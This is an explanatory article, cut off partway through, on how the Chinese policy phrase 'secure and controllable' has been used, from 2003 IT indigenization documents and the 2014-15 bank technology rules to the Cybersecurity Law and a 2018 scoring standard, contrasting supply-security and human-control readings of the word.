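# "Secure and controllable" technology in Chinese AI policy and its roots in IT indigenization

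## The Chinese terms and the two things "controllable" can mean

"Secure and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*) is a stock phrase of Chinese technology policy. Officials have applied it to computers, software and networks since at least 2003, mostly out of worry about foreign suppliers. Chinese leaders use a similar, slightly longer phrase for artificial intelligence, which they say must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Both phrases end in *kekong* (可控), "controllable", but the word may not mean the same thing in both.

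In the 2014 bank technology rules, regulators wanted controllable equipment to make banks less exposed to foreign companies. In official Chinese warnings about AI escaping human control, the danger is the AI itself. So when Xi Jinping, China's leader, asks for controllable AI, he could mean AI that stays under human control, AI that a foreign government cannot stop, or both. The difference matters to anyone abroad deciding whether Chinese talk of AI safety is an opening for cooperation or another reason for Chinese buyers to drop foreign chips.

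### The phrases, character by character

The Chinese terms are built from a few recurring characters. 安 (*an*) means calm or safe and 全 (*quan*) means whole; together they make *anquan*, the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. 可 (*ke*) works roughly like the English "-able", but it comes before the verb. The verbs that follow it in these terms are 控 (*kong*), to control; 靠 (*kao*), to lean on; and 信 (*xin*), to trust. 自 (*zi*) means self and 主 (*zhu*) means master, so *zizhu* means being one's own master.

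| Phrase | Chinese | Word for word | What officials usually apply it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and controllable | 安全可控, *anquan kekong* | safe/secure, control-able | IT equipment, and in the oldest texts imported equipment in particular |
| Safe, reliable and controllable | 安全、可靠、可控 | safe/secure, lean-on-able, control-able | AI |
| Independent and controllable | 自主可控, *zizhu kekong* | own-master, control-able | Technology that China can develop and supply itself |
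| Secure and reliable | 安全可靠, *anquan kekao* | safe/secure, lean-on-able | Domestic computing products on government testing and purchasing lists |
| Secure and trustworthy | 安全可信, *anquan kexin* | safe/secure, trust-able | Network products, and the chips and software behind generative AI |

The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safe" or "secure," so an English translator has to choose between them. The sentence 人工智能必须安全可控 can be correctly translated as "AI must be safe and controllable," which sounds like a line from a laboratory's safety policy, or as "AI must be secure and controllable," which sounds like a purchasing rule.

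Translators split between "safe" and "secure" even where the subject is plainly foreign supply. *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (Doshi, de la Bruyère and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2016 speech in which Xi sorted new technologies by how China should obtain them. In its English version, some "can be introduced but must be safe and controllable". Xi was talking about imports, though the last three words alone might suggest accidents. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that publishes Chinese technology policy in translation, uses "secure and controllable" in its English text of a policy document on the same subject, *Opinions Concerning Strengthening Information Security Protection Work* (2003). The English adjective is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese official meant, and the noun next to it is usually better evidence.

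*Zizhu* is ambiguous too. In industrial policy it refers to China's autonomy, but in writing about AI and robotics it can also describe a machine that acts by itself. Some translators write "autonomously controllable" for *zizhu kekong*, which an English reader could easily take for a remark about autonomous machines.

### The supply reading and the system reading

On the supply reading, "controllable" means that a foreign supplier or government cannot cut off, tamper with or exploit the technology. On the system reading, it means that people can direct, correct and stop the technology. To tell which meaning an official intends, it helps to ask what should be controlled, who should control it, whom or what the control should guard against, and how anyone can check.

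A hypothetical water company in a Chinese city buys a server from an American manufacturer and uses it to run an AI model that adjusts the pressure in the pipes. The model can only choose settings within fixed limits, and every change goes into a log. Control room staff can overrule the model or shut it down in seconds, and they practise doing so every month.

Under the system reading, "controllable" means that the control-room staff can control the model's behaviour, and the threat is a model that makes mistakes or acts outside its instructions. The water company passes the test for this, which is to run the system, read the logs, and see what happens when the model is given bad data or switched off.

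On the supply reading, the thing to control is the server, including its chips, its firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine) and its supply of spare parts. The company, and behind it the Chinese state, should control the server. The threat is the manufacturer, or the US government, which can give the manufacturer orders. An inspector would want to know who made the chips, who owns the patents and who can send the machine an update. The same server, running the same well-behaved model, fails this inspection because its parts come from abroad and its firmware accepts updates only from the manufacturer.

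The result would be reversed if the company switched to a Chinese server with Chinese chips and firmware, but during the same refit gave the model direct command of the valves, dropped the limits and stopped the monthly drill. Nobody in Washington could interfere with the machine any more, but it would be unclear whether the operators in the control room could still control it.

The two readings overlap in some cases, such as a hidden backdoor in the firmware, which would be a failure on both because an outsider who can send commands to the server can also override the staff. The readings can also conflict. Suppose the American manufacturer builds in a remote off switch. Someone worried about runaway AI would welcome another way to stop the machine. Someone worried about foreign suppliers also wants the machine to be stoppable, but would object to an American company holding the switch.

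The question about checking may be the most useful of the four, because the wording of Chinese policy is often too vague to answer the other three. An inspector can do much of a supply check on paper, using share registers, patents and certificates of origin, but a system check requires testing how the system behaves. A rule that calls for controllable technology but requires only the manufacturer's ownership papers is therefore a supply rule, however its preamble is worded.

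### Official uses before 2014

Chinese worry about foreign supply is much older than the phrase "secure and controllable." Feigenbaum (2017), in *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism*, traces it to the 1950s and the years that followed, when the Soviet Union stopped supplying China with key weapons and Mao Zedong and other leaders concluded that they had to end their dependence on foreigners for good. That history explains why the idea came easily to officials, but not when they began to use the word "controllable" for it.

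The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) says that "secure and controllable" had been in use for at least five years by 2013. The phrase was in use by 2003, when it appeared in the Chinese text of Document 27, from the State Informatization Leading Group, the senior body for bringing information technology into government and the economy. DigiChina dates the document to 7 September of that year. Its sixth part contains both of the older phrases, a few lines apart, and they have different meanings.

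*Anquan kekong* appears in a sentence calling for more research into secure and controllable technology "for imported information technology products" (对引进信息技术产品的安全可控技术研究). *Zizhu kekong* appears in a sentence about their replacements, which says that the country's basic networks and important information systems should, over time, come to consist mainly of independent and controllable equipment (以自主可控设备为主). The next sentence requires state-funded projects to buy domestic software, equipment and services.

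So in 2003 "secure and controllable" referred to making foreign products tolerable, on the assumption that China would be using them. The other phrase referred to indigenization, which meant replacing foreign technology with technology designed, owned or made in China. Xi drew much the same line thirteen years later in the speech that Doshi and colleagues quote, separating technologies that China may import if they are safe and controllable from those it must invent for itself. This gives some support to foreign companies that have argued, when rules with this phrase came along, that a foreign product ought to be able to qualify. The support is limited because the leading group also wanted indigenization and plainly preferred domestic equipment.

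Document 27 only partly answers the four questions. It treats imported IT as the thing to control but does not name who should control it, though the operators of Chinese networks are the obvious candidates. Its opening paragraphs describe the threat as a mix of viruses, leaks of secrets, online crime and attacks by "domestic and foreign hostile forces". The leading group asked for research on controllable technology and for better testing of security products in general, but it set no test of controllability that a product could pass or fail.

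The next dated use is in a plan for industry, a strategy issued on 19 March 2006 by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet). DigiChina's translation, *2006-2020 National Informatization Development Strategy* (2006), lists "indigenous and controllable core equipment" with processor chips and system software among the fields where China should aim for breakthroughs. DigiChina also translates *zizhu kekong* as "indigenous and controllable" in Document 27, so this is very probably the same phrase. The strategy's stated reason was that China relied mainly on imports for core technology and key equipment.

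In the same year, the State Council published its long-term plan for science and technology, which says that in fields vital to the economy and national security, "real core technologies cannot be bought". Chinese leaders have repeated this line in various forms ever since. *Key Core Technologies*, a glossary entry on party vocabulary from the Center for Strategic Translation, shows that the thinking behind the line was milder than its wording suggests. Chinese planners then expected companies to learn to make core technologies by joining the world economy, with foreign money and know-how, and they saw those technologies as necessary for China to modernise. The fear that foreigners might hold China's growth hostage became prominent in the following decade.

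The clearest supply rule of these years does not contain either phrase. On 22 June 2007 the Ministry of Public Security and three partner agencies (2007) issued the *信息安全等级保护管理办法* (2007), the Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security. The rules sort information systems into five levels by how much harm would follow if someone damaged them. Level three begins where damage would seriously harm public order or the public interest, or would harm national security at all. From that level up, under Article 21, operators have to choose information-security products that meet these conditions, among others:

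- Chinese citizens, Chinese companies or the Chinese state have invested in or control the maker, which is a legal entity in China.
- China has its own intellectual property in the core technology and key components.
- The maker declares that it has not deliberately left vulnerabilities, backdoors or trojans in the product.
- The product has an official certificate, if it belongs to a type in the certification catalogue.

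Information-security products are things like firewalls, so this was not a rule about every computer in the building. Within its scope, though, it is about as pure a case of the supply reading as one could ask for. A firewall from a wholly foreign company fails on ownership before anyone has switched it on. Only the backdoor condition concerns what the product does, and even there Article 21 asks for a declaration from the maker. (Operators did have to bring in testers for the system as a whole, once a year at level three, and under Article 22 the testing organisation needed Chinese investors and an all-Chinese staff.)

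*国家自主创新产品申报说明* (Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Finance, 2009) defined *zizhu* intellectual property by legal title. This guide belongs to a different programme, one for certifying "indigenous innovation" products, but it gives a good idea of official usage. The applicant had to own the rights in China through innovation that it had led, or to have acquired ownership or a right of use from a Chinese company, institution or citizen. *Zizhu* here refers to who holds the rights, not to how a product behaves.

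"Secure and controllable" reappeared in high-level policy on 28 June 2012, when the State Council (国务院, 2012) issued Document 23, on promoting information technology and protecting information security. One of its main goals was a marked rise in "the secure and controllable level of informatization equipment" (信息化装备的安全可控水平明显提高). Unlike in 2003, the phrase covered equipment in general, with no mention of imports. It also now had a "level", which suggests it could be measured, though the State Council did not explain how. Elsewhere in the document, the State Council complained that China's core technology was "under others' control" (受制于人), so the supply reading of "controllable" is the natural one.

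But *kekong* appears a second time in Document 23, where neither reading fits well. In a passage on merging the telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, the State Council called for a "manageable and controllable" (可管、可控) system to protect the security of online information and culture. Here the state controls what people see and hear, and the threat is content that officials consider harmful. A network could consist entirely of Chinese equipment and work exactly as its operators intend, yet still carry a programme that the Party objects to. This sense of "controllable" is more obviously relevant to chatbots, which generate text, than to servers.

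### The Snowden disclosures and what newspapers can show

In June 2013, *The Guardian* began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. Over several months, the documents showed how American technology and telecommunications companies had helped the US government spy abroad. Chinese officials had been writing about imported equipment for a decade, and they now had details of this spying.

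Before the leaks, according to The China Project, Chinese commentators had nicknamed eight American companies, including Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and Intel, the "Eight Guardian Warriors" and compared them to the eight foreign armies that invaded Beijing in 1900. In 2012 a committee of the US Congress had warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE might be open to Chinese spying, and it was natural for people in China to ask whether Cisco's equipment might be open to American spying.

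The best attempt to measure the effect of Snowden's disclosures is *Driven to Self-Reliance*, a 2025 study led from Oxford. Tan, Dallas and colleagues searched a database of more than 650 Chinese newspapers and collected articles from January 2005 to December 2021 with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title. The main collection has 482,220 articles, although they give the figure as over half a million in the abstract. They tracked how common two groups of terms were each month, one about technology security ("information security", "network security" and "data sovereignty") and one about decoupling from foreign technology, with terms such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance".

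Use of the security terms rose sharply around the time of the Snowden disclosures and stayed higher afterwards. Use of the decoupling terms began to rise sharply in April 2018, when the US government barred ZTE from buying essential American chips. Before the disclosures, newspapers that specialised in security wrote about technology security more than others did; afterwards general, economic and technology papers took it up as well. In April 2014 a writer in the *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's main training school, concluded from the disclosures that China "cannot always be tenants in cyberspace".

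An obvious rival explanation is Xi himself, who took over the Party in November 2012. Tan and colleagues answer that the newspapers did not change when Xi arrived, and that his speeches on science and technology did not change at first either. In those speeches he called for China's own innovation and also for more exchange with foreigners, and he did not mention network security until August 2013. But that was only nine months after he took over, and a new leader's priorities take time to reach the newspapers, so this answer is only fairly convincing for 2013 alone. The 2018 jump is better evidence because it came in the same month as a specific American decision and well away from any change of leader.

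Word counts of this kind are good for dating a change in official attention, because Chinese newspapers belong to parts of the party-state and their vocabulary reflects what officials want other officials and the public to hear. Tan and colleagues accept that in practice it will usually be impossible to tell whether officials had changed their minds or had merely received instructions. Word counts also can't show what a writer meant by a word. The study did not track *anquan kekong* or *zizhu kekong*, and its collection starts in 2005, two years after both phrases had appeared in Document 27. Read alongside the older texts, the study suggests that Snowden made an existing worry respectable and urgent across the bureaucracy, and that the language for it already existed.

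On 27 February 2014 the Party announced a new leading group for network security and informatization, chaired by Xi, and an industry ministry official publicly linked it to the Snowden affair. Tan and colleagues also counted policy documents from the Party's Central Committee, the legislature and the State Council, and found that "network security" became much more common in them after 2013. They left out documents from ministries and other lower-level bodies, where "secure and controllable" first became a detailed set of requirements, for the banks, in September 2014.

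## The bank technology rules of 2014 and 2015

On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), which then supervised the country's banks, and three other government bodies issued Document 39, which set a target for about 75% of the information technology in Chinese banking to be "secure and controllable" by 2019. On 26 December the CBRC and the industry ministry issued Document 317, a guide for 2014 and 2015 with a catalogue of what each type of product needed to qualify. They suspended the guide less than four months later.

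The CBRC sent the guide, Document 317, to banks but had not made it public by March 2015, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015). Outsiders know its contents mainly from law firms, consultants and trade officials, whose accounts agree on most points.

### How the CBRC defined the phrase

In Document 39, the CBRC defined secure and controllable technology as technology that meets banks' information-security needs and whose technology, outsourcing and supply-chain risks are controllable. The Chinese edition of KPMG's guide to the rules reproduces the Chinese wording, in which *kekong* ("controllable") describes the risks rather than the machines. In principle, then, a bank could satisfy the definition with a foreign computer as long as it kept those risks under control.

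Chen, Han and Zhang, of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, explain the three risks. Technology risk includes a bank losing the ability to identify, monitor and control problems in the products it uses. Outsourcing risk covers the loss of skills, interrupted business and leaked information that can result from using contractors. Supply-chain risk is the danger that a supplier stops delivering, or that patents and licences obstruct supply, so the bank cannot obtain repairs or upgrades and its systems eventually fail.

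The last of these matches the supply reading of "controllable" almost word for word. Technology risk is closer to the system reading, because it concerns whether a bank's own staff understand its systems well enough to correct them.

KPMG's Chinese edition also uses both of the older phrases in its list of the policy's aims: information technology should be *anquan kekong*, while important information systems should be *zizhu kekong*, independent and controllable. In the English edition, *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), the second aim becomes systems that "the organisation" can control independently, which sounds like a matter of the bank's own competence. But both editions describe Document 39 as a policy for getting domestic technology into banks.

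### The tests in Document 317

The catalogue had 68 sub-categories, including mainframes, cash machines, printers, office software and consulting. Entries listed the conditions a product or service had to meet, the share of it that had to qualify in 2015, and the method of evaluation. Morrison & Foerster's *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds In China* (2015) gives the fullest public account of which products faced which conditions, and is the source for most of this table.

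| Test | Products that faced it | What the supplier had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | All software; the built-in software in many types of hardware | File the code with the CBRC |
| Chinese intellectual property | Built-in software, and sometimes chips, in almost all network, storage and security hardware | Show that a Chinese party owned the rights, or held them long-term and could freely build on them |
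| Controllable supply chain | All hardware and software | Show that "technology risk and supply chain risk are controllable" |
| Local centres | Almost all hardware and software | Run research and service centres in China |
| Chinese encryption | Security modules in various types of computer | Use a module with Chinese certification, which the international standard did not have |

Some products also needed testing and certification, but the regulators did not explain what the tests were or who would run them. Service providers did not have to meet the intellectual-property test and only had to use tools that were secure and controllable, according to Chen Li-ling (2015), a Chinese-language analysis for a trade-law centre at National Chengchi University in Taiwan.

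The supply-chain test was the vaguest. Some commentators thought it required products to be made in China, which Morrison & Foerster considered perhaps too strict a reading. Even then, many foreign companies would have passed, because their factories were already in China. The ownership test was much harder for them. An American company could build a firewall in Shenzhen with Chinese engineers and still fail, because its parent company in California owned the rights to the firewall's built-in software. It could pass by giving a Chinese partner long-term rights to the software with no limits on further development, but that would help a likely competitor.

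The requirement for local centres could conflict with the CBRC's aim of moving banks from closed systems to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Open-source software from abroad may have no single supplier who could open a research centre in China, and Morrison & Foerster expected that the CBRC would have to resolve this.

### What 75% meant for a bank

Under Document 39, each bank had to raise its share of secure and controllable technology by at least 15% a year from 2015, until it reached at least 75% in 2019. The 15% must mean percentage points, because five yearly increases of 15 points from zero add up to exactly 75%. If the share had started at 15% in 2015 and grown by 15% of itself each year, it would have reached only about 26% by 2019.

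A hypothetical bank has 10,000 machines, none of which qualifies at the end of 2014. How hard the target is to meet depends mostly on how long the bank keeps its equipment. The last two columns assume that every machine the bank buys after 2014 qualifies.

| End of year | Minimum share | Machines that must qualify | Qualifying if machines last five years | Qualifying if machines last eight years |
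|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15% | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| 2016 | 30% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| 2017 | 45% | 4,500 | 6,000 | 3,750 |
| 2018 | 60% | 6,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 2019 | 75% | 7,500 | 10,000 | 6,250 |

A bank that replaces its machines every five years can keep buying some foreign equipment, because only three-quarters of its purchases need to qualify. A bank that keeps them for eight years would miss the target even if it never bought another foreign machine, and would have to scrap about 250 working machines a year to meet it. On a literal reading, a bank that started with 30% qualifying equipment would reach 75% by 2017, two years early.

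The 2015 quotas in Document 317 applied to new purchases and were often stricter than the overall path. The United States told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that all new servers, desktops and laptops, and half of new tablets and smartphones, had to qualify as secure and controllable, according to Reuters' *US questions China at WTO on banking technology restrictions* (2015). Morrison & Foerster also put the quota for security equipment at 100%, but the quota for specialised banking software at only 5, 10 or 15%, depending on the type of bank. For mainframes, operating systems and databases, KPMG expected banks to concentrate on research at first. Document 39 required banks to set aside at least 5% of their yearly IT budgets for research into secure and controllable systems.

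The regulators also had not explained how to calculate the target share, as Chen Li-ling points out. Suppose the 10,000 machines in the example cost $1,000 each and the bank also owns ten mainframes at $1 million each. If the CBRC counts machines, the bank can pass 75% without replacing any mainframes. If it goes by value, replacing every small machine gets the bank only to 50%, and it must replace five mainframes as well. In a self-assessment form of early 2015, the CBRC asked banks for their total number of devices, which suggests that it may have meant to count machines. It also asked for the nationality of the manufacturers.

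### Security or protectionism

Schaub (2015), also of King & Wood Mallesons, thinks the rules were at least partly a response to Edward Snowden's disclosures about PRISM, the US programme for collecting data from American internet companies, because Chinese banks depended heavily on foreign suppliers. They ran their most important operations on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage. The banks could not see the source code for much of this technology, so they had trouble fixing faults without the supplier. Any regulator might worry about so many banks relying on so few companies.

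Asian Legal Business reported that Chinese government-affiliated experts defended the rules against the charge of unfairness by pointing out that political opposition in Washington had largely shut Huawei and ZTE out of the American telecoms market. This is a decent argument about double standards, but it does not show that the CBRC's tests would make banks safer.

Foreign governments and companies mostly accepted that China could regulate bank security, but objected to how it did so. In its WTO filing in March 2015, the United States asked, "Could China explain what 'controllable' means?" It also asked whether "indigenous" software meant software written mainly by Chinese nationals, written on Chinese territory or copyrighted in China. WTO rules generally forbid a government from treating imports worse than similar domestic goods. Chen Li-ling thought the bank rules might well break them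 but could not reach a firm conclusion, partly because the CBRC's definition of Chinese intellectual property did not resolve these same questions about what counted as indigenous.

On 13 April, 31 trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan wrote to the Party's leading group for cyberspace. In the letter, published by the American business council USCIB (2015), they argued that the rules discriminated against foreign suppliers and would make Chinese networks less secure, because banks could no longer choose the products that suited them best. The associations' members wanted to keep selling to Chinese banks, which is a reason to discount their concern for Chinese security somewhat. But some people in banking had a similar worry. *China suspends invasive cyber security rules*, an iTnews article with Reuters reporting, quotes a banker at a foreign bank in China who found the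 government's concern reasonable but the rules "technically impossible" to follow. In the same article, Gene Cao, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that if domestic equipment failed, the banks would take the blame, not necessarily the CBRC.

The quotas seem to follow how easily a bank could find a Chinese substitute, which is some evidence that security was not the only aim. If it were, one would expect the strictest quotas for the products that could do the most damage if someone tampered with them. Firewalls fit that pattern, though ordinary laptops at 100% and core banking software at 15% or less do not. However, a cautious security official might also start with whatever is easiest to replace, since a botched change of core software could stop a bank from working. The evidence for an industrial motive doesn't rest on the quotas alone, because the regulators had named the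 growth of "strategic emerging industries" among the purposes of Document 39.

### What filing source code would have achieved

Suppliers closely guard their source code, the human-readable text of a program. Before 2015, many foreign companies had refused to file theirs even with China's voluntary copyright register, although this left them with weaker legal protection. They feared that filed code might reach competitors or help someone find weaknesses in products used around the world. Schaub adds that US export restrictions might have stopped some companies from handing over code at all.

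Reading source code can improve security, because a skilled reviewer may find an accidental flaw or a backdoor. But to check the router in a bank's server room, an inspector has to read the code, build it into a working program, confirm that the router runs that same program, and repeat the process after every update. The law firms describe a duty to file code for the record, but none describes such a procedure. On 12 February 2015 the CBRC said that it was still studying the details.

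Filing source code is also a poor defence against the practice Snowden disclosed. According to Reuters, his disclosures showed that American spy agencies planted code in technology exports. If an agency adds code after a product leaves the factory, the source code that the manufacturer files will not contain it.

The source code might have helped with a different problem, a supplier pulling out of China, because Chinese engineers could in theory have used it to keep the abandoned product running. This would have increased control in the sense of secure supply, but only if licences allowed it. Industry groups later told the CBRC that standard licences usually forbid banks to disclose a supplier's code, or hold it in reserve, without the owner's permission.

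The source-code filing requirement did not mention nationality, and a foreign product could have met it without changes. In practice it would probably have favoured Chinese suppliers, who had less to fear from their own regulator. So, as written, it would have done more for localization than for security, although the CBRC could have changed that by setting up proper inspections. The ownership test, like the one in the 2007 rules for security products, concerned only supply.

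Morrison & Foerster describe a gentler approach from December 2014, when a Chinese standards committee and a certification centre circulated a draft pledge for technology suppliers. Suppliers would promise to leave out hidden interfaces, to get the user's consent before controlling a product remotely, and to let users switch remote control off. Where necessary, they would also give an accredited tester the means to check. The pledge directly addressed the worry about backdoors, and a company from any country could sign it.

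Mozur (2015), in *New Rules in China Upset Western Tech Companies*, reported from a copy of the rules that suppliers would have to accept invasive audits and build backdoors into their products. The law firms' summaries list no backdoor requirement, though Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015) explains that a draft counterterrorism law from the same period required something similar of telecoms and internet companies. The claim that the bank rules required backdoors is therefore less certain than the claim about source code.

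On the four questions, the bank rules fall mostly on the supply side. Banks were to control their hardware, software and services under CBRC supervision. The main threats were foreign suppliers and the governments behind them, though the CBRC was also concerned about ordinary faults that bank staff could not fix. The checks were filed code, proof of ownership, self-assessments, a yearly CBRC review and some product testing that nobody had yet specified. The definition in Document 39 allowed for the system reading, but most of the known tests in Document 317 did not measure control in that sense.

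### Suspension and the fate of the target

The CBRC began to soften its position before the suspension. In its clarification of 12 February, it promised to hear more opinions on source code. It also relaxed the ownership test for software bundled with a product, requiring only proof of a legal source. KPMG reports a further assurance that banks did not necessarily have to consider a product's nationality, and that foreign companies could qualify if they shared core technology and cooperated with Chinese partners. The sharing condition was still a heavy burden for companies whose business depended on keeping that technology to themselves.

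Banks still had to submit their plans by 15 March. In a notice dated 13 April, the same day as the trade associations' letter, the CBRC and the industry ministry suspended Document 317. They cited the opinions of "financial institutions in the banking industry and related parties" and said they would amend and reissue the rules. The letter is unlikely to have caused the suspension, since the notice has the same date and Reuters had already reported in March that China had agreed to a delay. Months of American pressure and the banks' own reluctance probably both contributed, but the notice does not show how much each mattered.

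Three days later Zhao Zeliang, who ran the network security department of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), met foreign trade associations. According to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, he told them that parts of the guide were inconsistent with China's national principles and positions and needed revision. He added that the central government would continue to require the CBRC to improve banking security. The CBRC made similar points in a statement to the *Financial Times*. It promised to respect WTO rules and called information security in banking "completely necessary", according to Pinsent Masons' *China suspends banking technology regulations, says it will conform to WTO rules*, which reproduces the statement.

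In August 2015 the CBRC called in Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and other Western companies to discuss bringing the rules back. This time it told them it had consulted the Commerce Ministry and WTO experts. Eighteen industry groups responded on 14 September in SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015). They asked the CBRC to judge the risks to a bank's whole system and leave the choice of products to the bank, and they objected to source-code disclosure and to encryption standards used only in China. They also asked it to publish a draft of the revised rules before putting them into force, which suggests they had no full public text to comment on.

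The CBRC does not seem to have published a replacement for Document 317. A 2018 report on China's trade practices by Japan's trade ministry, METI, still had a separate heading for the bank equipment rules, but this shows only that Japanese officials were still following the issue.

The 75% target came from Document 39, and in USITO's account the suspension covered only Document 317, so the target formally remained after the catalogue was suspended. Some banks were already acting on the target, or at least on the thinking behind it. Technology departments at large banks had been trying out Chinese equipment since early 2014, mostly in non-critical work, and Schaub reports that big foreign suppliers seemed to have received far fewer orders from Chinese banks that year. When the rules came up again in August 2015, Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules* reported that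 suppliers worried officials would unofficially discourage banks from buying foreign equipment, whatever the final text required. Without the catalogue, banks had no official list of what counted as secure and controllable, and so no agreed way to show in 2019 that they had reached 75%.

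## The Cybersecurity Law and the 2018 standard for scoring products

The term "secure and controllable" appeared in a national law less than three months after the bank catalogue was suspended, and in 2018 the government issued a standard for scoring how secure and controllable products were. The new tests depended less on who owned a product and more on what its supplier could do to the customer, so foreign companies could in principle pass them.

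### Two laws, two phrases

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the National Security Law on 1 July 2015. Article 25 requires the state to "achieve the security and controllability of core network and information technologies" (实现……安全可控), critical infrastructure, and information systems and data in important fields. Critical infrastructure here means systems such as power grids and banking networks, whose failure would harm national security or the public.

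Article 24, just before it, uses the other phrase, *zizhu kekong*, and commits the state to faster development of "independent and controllable" strategic technologies. So the legislature kept the two phrases separate, as the leading group had in Document 27 of 2003. Neither article includes a definition, a test or a penalty.

At the same session, the Standing Committee gave a first reading to a bill that became the Cybersecurity Law. According to Gao Hongjing, of China's National Research Center for Information Technology Security, the bill had its second reading in June 2016, its third that October and its final vote on 7 November. Although the phrase "secure and controllable" was already available, the legislators wrote "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信, *anquan kexin*) in the Cybersecurity Law. The clause requires national and provincial governments to promote secure and trustworthy network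 products and services, and seems to have been added in the second draft.

The clause was in Article 16 of the law as passed, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018). It remained in the law after the October 2025 amendments and is now in Article 17, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The amendments also added an article on AI, which covers research, computing power, ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision but does not use "controllable" either.

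USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law* reports that four days after the vote, Zhao Zeliang, the CAC official who had explained the suspension of the bank rules, equated "secure and reliable", "secure and trustworthy" and "indigenous and controllable". His statement gave foreign suppliers reason to doubt that "trustworthy" was a concession, even though a company can earn trust without handing over control. Zhao said all three were requirements only for companies and products that sold into critical information infrastructure and might affect national security. He denied that they were trade barriers and promised equal treatment for foreign and domestic products.

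Those statements are hard to reconcile. If "trustworthy" means the same as "indigenous and controllable", it is not obvious how a foreign product could ever be trustworthy. One way to reconcile them is to read *zizhu* as describing the customer, who should be master of the equipment whoever made it. Standards writers adopted a similar definition two years later, but in the indigenous innovation programme of 2009 officials had used *zizhu* to mean legal title.

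### What the Cybersecurity Law requires

The clause on trustworthy products only tells governments what to promote, and buyers face no penalty under it for choosing something else. Other parts of the law put more pressure on suppliers and buyers. Under Article 24 in the current numbering, every supplier of network products has to:

- leave out malicious programs;
- tell users about any function that collects their information, and get their consent;
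- keep up security maintenance for the period that the rules or the contract set.

A supplier that stops maintenance early and refuses to correct this faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000), which is small for a large technology company. Still, the article contains most of what CAC officials meant by "controllable", and it applies to both Chinese and foreign suppliers.

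Buyers face much larger penalties. Under Article 37, an operator of critical information infrastructure needs a national security review before it buys a network product that may affect national security. Suppose a power company spends 10 million yuan on routers without the required review. Under Article 67, it must stop using them and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price, or 10 million to 100 million yuan. The managers responsible are each fined up to 100,000 yuan.

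The operator, not the maker of the routers, pays this fine, so a purchasing manager who is unsure whether a foreign router needs a review has a good reason to buy one that nobody is likely to question. This would push buyers towards Chinese equipment even if the reviewers were neutral.

### From controllable products to interrupted supply

The CAC announced the review in May 2014, before the bank rules, and applied it first to cloud services for Party and government offices. At a conference in Wuhan in September 2016, Zhao said the review focused on "security and controllability", according to USITO's *Zhao Zeliang's Thoughts on Cybersecurity Review Regime*. Reviewers wanted to prevent suppliers from illegally controlling, disturbing or interrupting their customers' systems, or illegally collecting and using those customers' information. Zhao said the review applied equally to all countries,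 though he also cited Snowden as proof that countries with a technological lead could abuse that lead.

In February 2017 the CAC published draft measures for extending the review to network products more widely. Hunton, an American law firm, noted that the draft still did not give exact requirements for a "secure and controllable" product. Reviewers would instead assess a set of risks. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Review Takes Shape in China*, an article on a law firm's blog, describes the same list:

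- Someone might unlawfully control, interfere with or interrupt the product.
- Problems might arise during development, delivery or technical support.
- The supplier might use the product to collect or use customers' data illegally.
- The supplier might exploit customers' dependence on it to compete unfairly or harm them in other ways.

The trial measures of 2 May 2017 kept most of this and also had a final catch-all for "other risks that could harm national security". In *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, Triolo, Sacks and colleagues read this as letting the government set the scope of a review however it wanted. They found that the CAC's review office, with staff on loan from other agencies, had informally reviewed a few foreign products by late 2017, but they doubted that it could handle many.

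In April 2020 the CAC and eleven other agencies replaced the 2017 trial measures, which had opened with the aim of making network products more "secure and controllable". The new measures aimed instead to protect the supply chain of critical information infrastructure. Reviewers now had to consider the risk that supply would be interrupted for "political, diplomatic or trade" reasons, and how much harm an interruption would do to the operator's business.

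The 2017 draft also mentioned interruption, but there it meant that someone might stop a product from running. In 2020 it meant that someone might stop the operator from getting more of the product, or spare parts and support for it. This is almost purely the supply reading of "controllable", although the word no longer appeared in the opening article. The American ban on chip sales to ZTE in 2018 makes the change easy to understand.

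The version that took effect in February 2022 kept the test for interrupted supply. It also extended reviews to the data handling of online platforms and required any platform with personal information on more than a million users to apply for a review before listing its shares abroad.

In the best-known review of a foreign supplier, the CAC announced in May 2023 that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed and that operators of critical information infrastructure should stop buying them. It cited relatively serious cybersecurity problems and a major risk to the supply chain, but did not publish its reviewers' findings. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Micron had failed because of a flaw in its chips or because it was American.

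### The official definition

The fullest official definition of "secure and controllable" is in a national standard from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The general principles are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018). According to this text, the aim is to protect three rights of the user:

- Data control. Users can control their own data, and the supplier does not obtain it in any form without authorisation.
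- Product control. Users can control their products independently, and the supplier does not control or manipulate them over the network without authorisation.
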